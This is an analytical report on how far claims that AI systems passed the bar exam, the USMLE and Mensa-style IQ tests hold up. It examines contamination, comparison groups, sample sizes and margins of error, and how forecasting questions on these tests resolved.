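OpenAI reported in 2023 that 0% of the bar exam questions appeared in GPT-4's main training data, compared with 39% for the LSAT, the law school entrance test. The main text of the 2023 draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues doesn't mention a contamination check, so a critic who read only that could conclude that nobody had run one. The final version, from April 2024, adds that they worked with OpenAI to check each question.

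OpenAI did check for contamination, contrary to the charge that it hadn't, but the check doesn't fully rule it out. OpenAI searched for exact strings of text from the questions and ignored the answers, so it could have missed a reworded question or a web page that discussed only the answer. It also did not check the data it used for fine-tuning. The table lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, but 400 is the number of points, and the exam has 208 questions and tasks. This may be a labelling error, but it makes the row harder to interpret.

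Martínez's replication shows that Katz and colleagues reported the MBE result accurately. It can't show whether GPT-4 had memorized the answers, because he gave the same model the same kind of official questions, and a model that had memorized them would also have passed.

### How the researchers and NCBE responded

Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. They told Reuters that they considered the 90th percentile conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. Neither reason addresses the main objection, which is about the choice of comparison group. Most candidates in February 2019 were still repeaters, and marking the essays more strictly affects only GPT-4's score.

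The paper was about passing the exam and gave the percentile only in a footnote, but Katz and colleagues later defended the percentile in public. Katz's university also presented their work as proof that AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans", which is a much broader claim than passing the exam.

Katz and colleagues had a better reply on the essays. In their draft, they say they gave "blinded samples" of the answers to peers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. Martínez described these reviewers as independent lawyers, though Katz and colleagues called them only peers in the draft. In the final version, they changed "blinded samples" to "selected samples" and added that they had marked conservatively and could not replicate NCBE's grading process. The peer review makes a large error less likely, but it is weaker evidence if the reviewers knew that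 a machine had written the answers or if the researchers chose which answers to send.

The same version lists Martínez's paper in its references. Its main text compares GPT-4's score with the pass marks, which is the comparison the evidence supports, and gives no percentile for the exam as a whole.

NCBE neither verified nor disputed the score. In *An NCBE Anniversary, NextGen Bar Exam Developments, and Thoughts on ChatGPT-4*, its president, Gundersen (2023), wrote that the organisation had no part in the study and that the result was "not that surprising". She also wrote that when a colleague asked GPT-4 a legal research question, it answered correctly but cited a supporting case that apparently did not exist.

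Her colleague Oranje (2023), in *AI and the Bar Exam*, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not achieved a perfect score. He thought a system with access to so much legal expertise should be able to work out the answers. He blamed the general data behind ChatGPT, which includes a lot of material from non-experts. Martínez raised the issue of fairness, since a model trained on a vast amount of text is in effect taking an open-book version of an exam that human candidates sit without books.

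### What an open bar exam question now measures

GPT-4 passed the UBE by such a wide margin that another simulated pass would reveal little about newer and stronger models. Scoring in the top 10% is harder. On Martínez's curve, the top 10% of first-timers starts at about 331, close to the July 2025 figure for all takers. A model that wrote no better than GPT-4 would need 191 out of 200 on the MBE to reach that score. Most models could gain points more easily on the essays, so the outcome would depend heavily on who graded them, and grading was the weakest part of the GPT-4 test.

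The NextGen exam will make such claims harder to check. It won't have a separate multiple-choice score, so nobody will be able to compare a model with human candidates separately on the multiple-choice and written questions, as Martínez did. Unless NCBE starts releasing the written questions or tests models itself, a claim that an AI has passed the new exam will have to be based on practice material.

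## Judging claims on medical licensing exams and IQ tests

Claims that an AI has passed the USMLE or reached Mensa's standard are based on practice material, because outsiders can't get the real tests. How much that matters depends on how far the score is from the threshold. In early 2023, ChatGPT's USMLE scores were so close to the pass mark that small choices about which questions to use and how to mark them decided whether it passed. Later models scored far above it. IQ claims are harder to settle, since the same model can get very different scores on published and unpublished questions.

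### ChatGPT and the 60% pass mark

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (February 2023) that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three Steps. They downloaded 376 official sample questions, removed those with images, and gave ChatGPT the rest in three formats: open-ended, multiple choice as printed, and multiple choice with a request to explain each choice. Two physicians marked the answers independently, and a third settled disagreements.

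Only the multiple-choice questions as printed match what candidates see. ChatGPT's answers to some of them were "indeterminate", so the study gives each score with those answers left out and with them counted:

| Step | Indeterminate answers left out | Indeterminate answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
| Step 2 CK | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% |

The USMLE counts unanswered questions as wrong, so the right-hand column is fairer. Every score in it is below the approximate pass mark of 60%. Even in the more generous column, only the Step 3 score reaches 60%. News sites had nevertheless announced in January that AI had passed the exam.

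Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, tested the same chatbot on official sample questions, and it scored 64.4% on Step 1 and 57.8% on Step 2. The Step 1 score was 28 points above the 36.1% that Kung and colleagues got from largely the same material. On questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students, ChatGPT scored 44% for Step 1 and 42% for Step 2. A forecast that accepted any "USMLE-style" questions could therefore have been judged right or wrong depending on which questions were used.

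### The examiners' own test

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) co-sponsors the USMLE. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (2023), its researchers Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues investigated whether scores on sample questions carry over to a real exam. They criticised Kung and colleagues for claiming ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range", although the version of that paper on PubMed Central uses the milder phrase "now approaches the passing range".

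Yaneva and colleagues put all 377 official sample questions to ChatGPT 3.5 three times in February and March 2023, with no extra instructions and a new session for each question. Two raters marked each response and accepted it only if ChatGPT chose the correct option and no other. The researchers included questions with images but gave ChatGPT only the text.

| Step | Questions | First run | Second run | Third run |
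|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step 2 CK | 120 | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Step 3 | 137 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

The paper's text mentions one Step 3 run below 60%, but its results table shows two. The three runs average 60.3%. ChatGPT's best run would satisfy a forecast of 60% on the Step 3 samples, but its first run would not. ChatGPT answered 76 of the 377 questions (20%) correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

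The sample sets for Step 1 and Step 2 CK were about as hard as the real exams, but the Step 3 set was noticeably easier. Yaneva and colleagues judged that on a real Step 3 exam, ChatGPT would probably have scored below 60% on at least two of the three runs. That estimate leaves out the simulated cases, which also count toward the score. They concluded that its performance was consistent with passing Step 1 and Step 2 CK, but did not prove that it would pass either. Examiners build each real exam to a detailed specification and then equate the scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between versions. The sample sets follow a condensed version of that specification, with looser control of difficulty.

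NBME has an interest in defending its exam, but it has data that outsiders lack, including how human candidates did on each question. Questions that were hard for people were only slightly more likely to be hard for ChatGPT, with correlations of about 0.2 on Steps 1 and 2 CK and almost zero on Step 3. ChatGPT got only 32% of questions on biostatistics, research ethics and related topics right, compared with 67% of the others. With a few more statistics questions in the sample, it could have scored below the pass mark on Step 1.

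Dropping the image questions also changes the exam, and it raised ChatGPT's first Step 1 score from 60.8% to 66.7%. ChatGPT got between 41% and 52% of the Step 1 image questions right without seeing the images, well above chance but below its score on the text-only questions. In some responses it described graphs it had never received.

Contamination was a smaller problem. The USMLE published the questions in 2022, after GPT-3.5 was trained, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Models trained later may have memorised them.

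### How much 120 questions can settle

A score on a sample of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on the much larger pool from which examiners could build an exam. If the sample is a random draw from that pool, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For 60% correct on 120 questions, the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.088, so the margin is about 9 percentage points either way. The model's true level could plausibly be from 51% to 69%.

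ChatGPT's 64.2% on Step 1 has almost the same margin, so its true level could be above or below the pass mark. Its average of 70% on Step 2 CK is more convincing, because the bottom of the range is about 62%. Running the same 120 questions again would average out the chatbot's inconsistency, but it wouldn't correct for a selection of questions that happened to favor it. Cutting the margin to 3 points at this level would take about 1,000 questions.

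Human candidates' scores also depend on which questions they get. On a real Step 1 exam of 280 questions, the margin at 60% would still be nearly 6 points. But a narrow pass still counts for a human candidate, because the licensing rules depend on the official result, not the candidate's true level. The margin matters more for an AI because its sample score is used to estimate how it would do on an exam it hasn't taken. The formula also accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn, not for a sample set that is easier than the real exam, as the Step 3 set was.

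Passing is also a modest standard. Yaneva and colleagues report that first-time candidates from accredited US schools average about two standard deviations above the pass mark, so ChatGPT scored well below a typical candidate even where it appeared to pass.

### Scores above 90%

GPT-4 scored high enough to make the margin much less important. In July 2023, OpenEvidence (2023), which makes a medical AI system for doctors, compared its system with earlier results for GPT-4. It noted that GPT-4 had scored 2 points higher on NBME's paid self-assessments than on the official sample exam, and described this as a 14% lower error rate. Those figures imply that GPT-4 scored about 86% on the official sample exam.

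OpenEvidence claimed that its system scored over 90% on 325 official sample questions without images. The margin of error for a 90% score on that many questions is about 3 points. Such a system would fail the real exam only if the sample questions were about 30 points easier. In tests by Gilson and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 20 points lower on commercial Step 1 questions than on official ones. A drop that large from 90% would still leave a score about 10 points above the pass mark.

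The comparisons with other systems are weaker. OpenEvidence advertised 31% fewer errors than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but acknowledged on the same page that it couldn't compare the two directly. Google had tested its model on MedQA, a collection of practice questions from test-preparation websites. MedQA questions usually have four options, while the official samples tend to have five, so guessing scores 25% instead of 20%. About half of MedQA's questions are labelled Step 1, and the rest are not divided between Step 2 and Step 3. Readers should therefore check which of these sets any reported "USMLE score" is based on.

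In August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that its system had scored 100% on the USMLE. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation, but gives no details of the questions for either score. If OpenEvidence reused the 2022 sample exam, which had been public for three years, some of the systems may have trained on the questions. OpenEvidence also offers a search engine, and a score from a system that looks up medical literature while answering is comparable to a score on an open-book exam. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, agreed that a USMLE score isn't the best way to evaluate his system in a clinical setting.

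Independent testing has found lower scores that are still clear passes. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, Bou Dargham (2026) tested the free versions of five chatbots between 10 February and 5 March 2025. The test used 119 official Step 1 questions, 23 of them with images, and left out one that needed audio. Grok 2 got 91.6% right and ChatGPT-4 got 79.8%. DeepSeek came last at 72.3% because it couldn't process images, but it got 89.6% of the text-only questions right. Its overall score has a margin of error of 8 points, so the whole range is above 60%.

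| System and year of test | Questions | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, 2023 | 377 official samples, all Steps | 58–72%, by Step and run | NBME researchers |
| OpenEvidence, 2023 | 325 official samples, no images | Over 90% | OpenEvidence |
| Five free chatbots, 2025 | 119 official Step 1 samples | 72–92% | Bou Dargham |
| SCAI (University at Buffalo), 2025 | Step 3 questions | 95.1% | Its developers |
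| GPT-5, 2025 | Not specified | 97% | OpenEvidence |
| OpenEvidence, 2025 | Not specified | 100% | OpenEvidence |

The table is good evidence that AI systems can pass the multiple-choice parts of the USMLE, but it is a poor basis for ranking them. The testers used different questions, and several tested their own products. Even on the same 119 questions, Grok's lead of about 7 points over Microsoft's Copilot could be due to chance. Such differences would matter for a forecast with a very high threshold, like Manifold's markets on a perfect MCAT score, where a single question could change the outcome.

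### The Mensa question

On 5 March 2020 Metaculus opened *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher*, a question whose full title names a Mensa admission test. By March 2025, 103 people had made forecasts, and the median date was 3 December 2025. In July 2025 the question was still open, with 105 forecasters and a median of 26 January 2026.

Between those two dates, OpenAI's o3 model appeared to reach the threshold. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on Mensa Norway's public online test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The score came from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website that gives IQ tests to AI models. It was the average of seven runs, which is a fairer measure than the best run.

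IQ scales usually have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 99th percentile, and the 98th percentile starts at about 131. But some tests use a standard deviation of 24, which would put 136 at only the 93rd percentile. A judge therefore needs to know the scale before accepting an IQ score as proof.

The median date moved later by almost eight weeks, whereas it should have moved to April 2025 or earlier if forecasters had widely accepted o3's score as settling the question. Forecasts were still divided, with a quarter of the probability in July 2025 on dates before 20 November 2024. Some users may have thought an earlier model had already qualified, or may not have updated old forecasts.

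The question's title specifies an admission test, and Mensa International doesn't accept online ones, which is a good reason to reject the score from the Norwegian test. Anyone can take that test at home and repeat it, and its questions may be in a model's training data. Whether a practice test counts should depend on the question's current criteria.

The public test is also short, with only 35 questions. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, o1, got 25 of them right. That put it ahead of about nine in ten people, which is an IQ of roughly 120. The margin of error for that score is about 5 questions either way. This is only a rough estimate because the questions vary widely in difficulty, but it shows how much a few puzzles can affect the result.

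### Published and unpublished IQ questions

Lott also wrote a set of questions that he keeps offline, so that models can't have seen them in training. The same models did worse on it in April 2025:

| Model | Public Mensa Norway test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 136 (99th percentile) | 116 (86th) | 20 points |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 106 (66th) | 97 (42nd) | 9 points |
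| OpenAI GPT-4o | 95 (37th) | 64 (1st) | 31 points |

*Percentiles assume a standard deviation of 15.*

Contamination is an obvious explanation for the models' lower IQ scores on the unpublished test, but it may not be the only one. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* describes that test as harder. A harder test shouldn't lower IQ scores if the scale is based on how people did on the same questions, because those people would have found it harder too. The gap therefore suggests that the models had some advantage on the public test, that the two scales don't match, or both. TrackingAI published no margins of error with the April 2025 scores, and CryptoSlate criticised it for not explaining how it converted answers into IQs.

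The format of the questions also matters. The text-only version of OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test, while the version that could process images scored 86. A text-only model can't process a visual puzzle directly, so someone presumably had to describe the shapes in words. A good description can make the puzzle easier by identifying the features that matter, which human candidates have to find for themselves.

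By July 2026, the contamination objection had become much weaker. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, gives GPT-5.6 a score of 136 on TrackingAI's unpublished test. It was the first model to exceed 130 there, and the version that processes images did equally well. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, at the 97.7th percentile, just short of Mensa's threshold.

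The answer to the Mensa question therefore depends on which test counts:

| What the criteria accept | First qualifying score |
|---|---|
| Mensa's public online test | o3's 136, April 2025 |
| An unpublished IQ test without Mensa supervision | GPT-5.6's 136, July 2026 |
| A supervised Mensa admission test | None of these scores |

The forecasters' median of January 2026 falls between the first two dates, so it looks nine months late if we use the earlier date and about six months early if we use the later one. The title best fits the strictest reading, under which even GPT-5.6's score would not count.

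Metaculus' newer question, *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ* (2025), avoids the problem of admission by dropping Mensa, and requires a test that is not in the training data. In late 2025 its ten forecasters had a median date of 2 April 2026, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and October 2026. GPT-5.6's score is above 130 and came within that period. Whether it satisfies the question depends on Metaculus accepting a private test with an unexplained scale.

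### An IQ-style question that resolved in nine weeks

The day after the Mensa question opened, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked in *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test* whether the AI of the time could solve at least 20% of a set of new puzzles resembling those in IQ tests. The question resolved Yes on 11 May 2020, just over nine weeks after it opened. By the end, its 92 forecasters put the probability of Yes at 99%.

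A share of tasks solved is much easier to check than a percentile, because nobody has to find a human comparison group, choose an IQ scale or decide whether an AI can sit an admission test. The words "previously unseen" also made contamination part of the question from the start. The short deadline also helped, as forecasting was due to close on 17 May.

The clearer question was also narrower. Solving 20% of a set of tasks does not translate into an IQ, and the result did not indicate when AI would match the top 2% of people. The final forecast of 99% also came late, so it is weak evidence of foresight, like the final forecast on the MATH benchmark.
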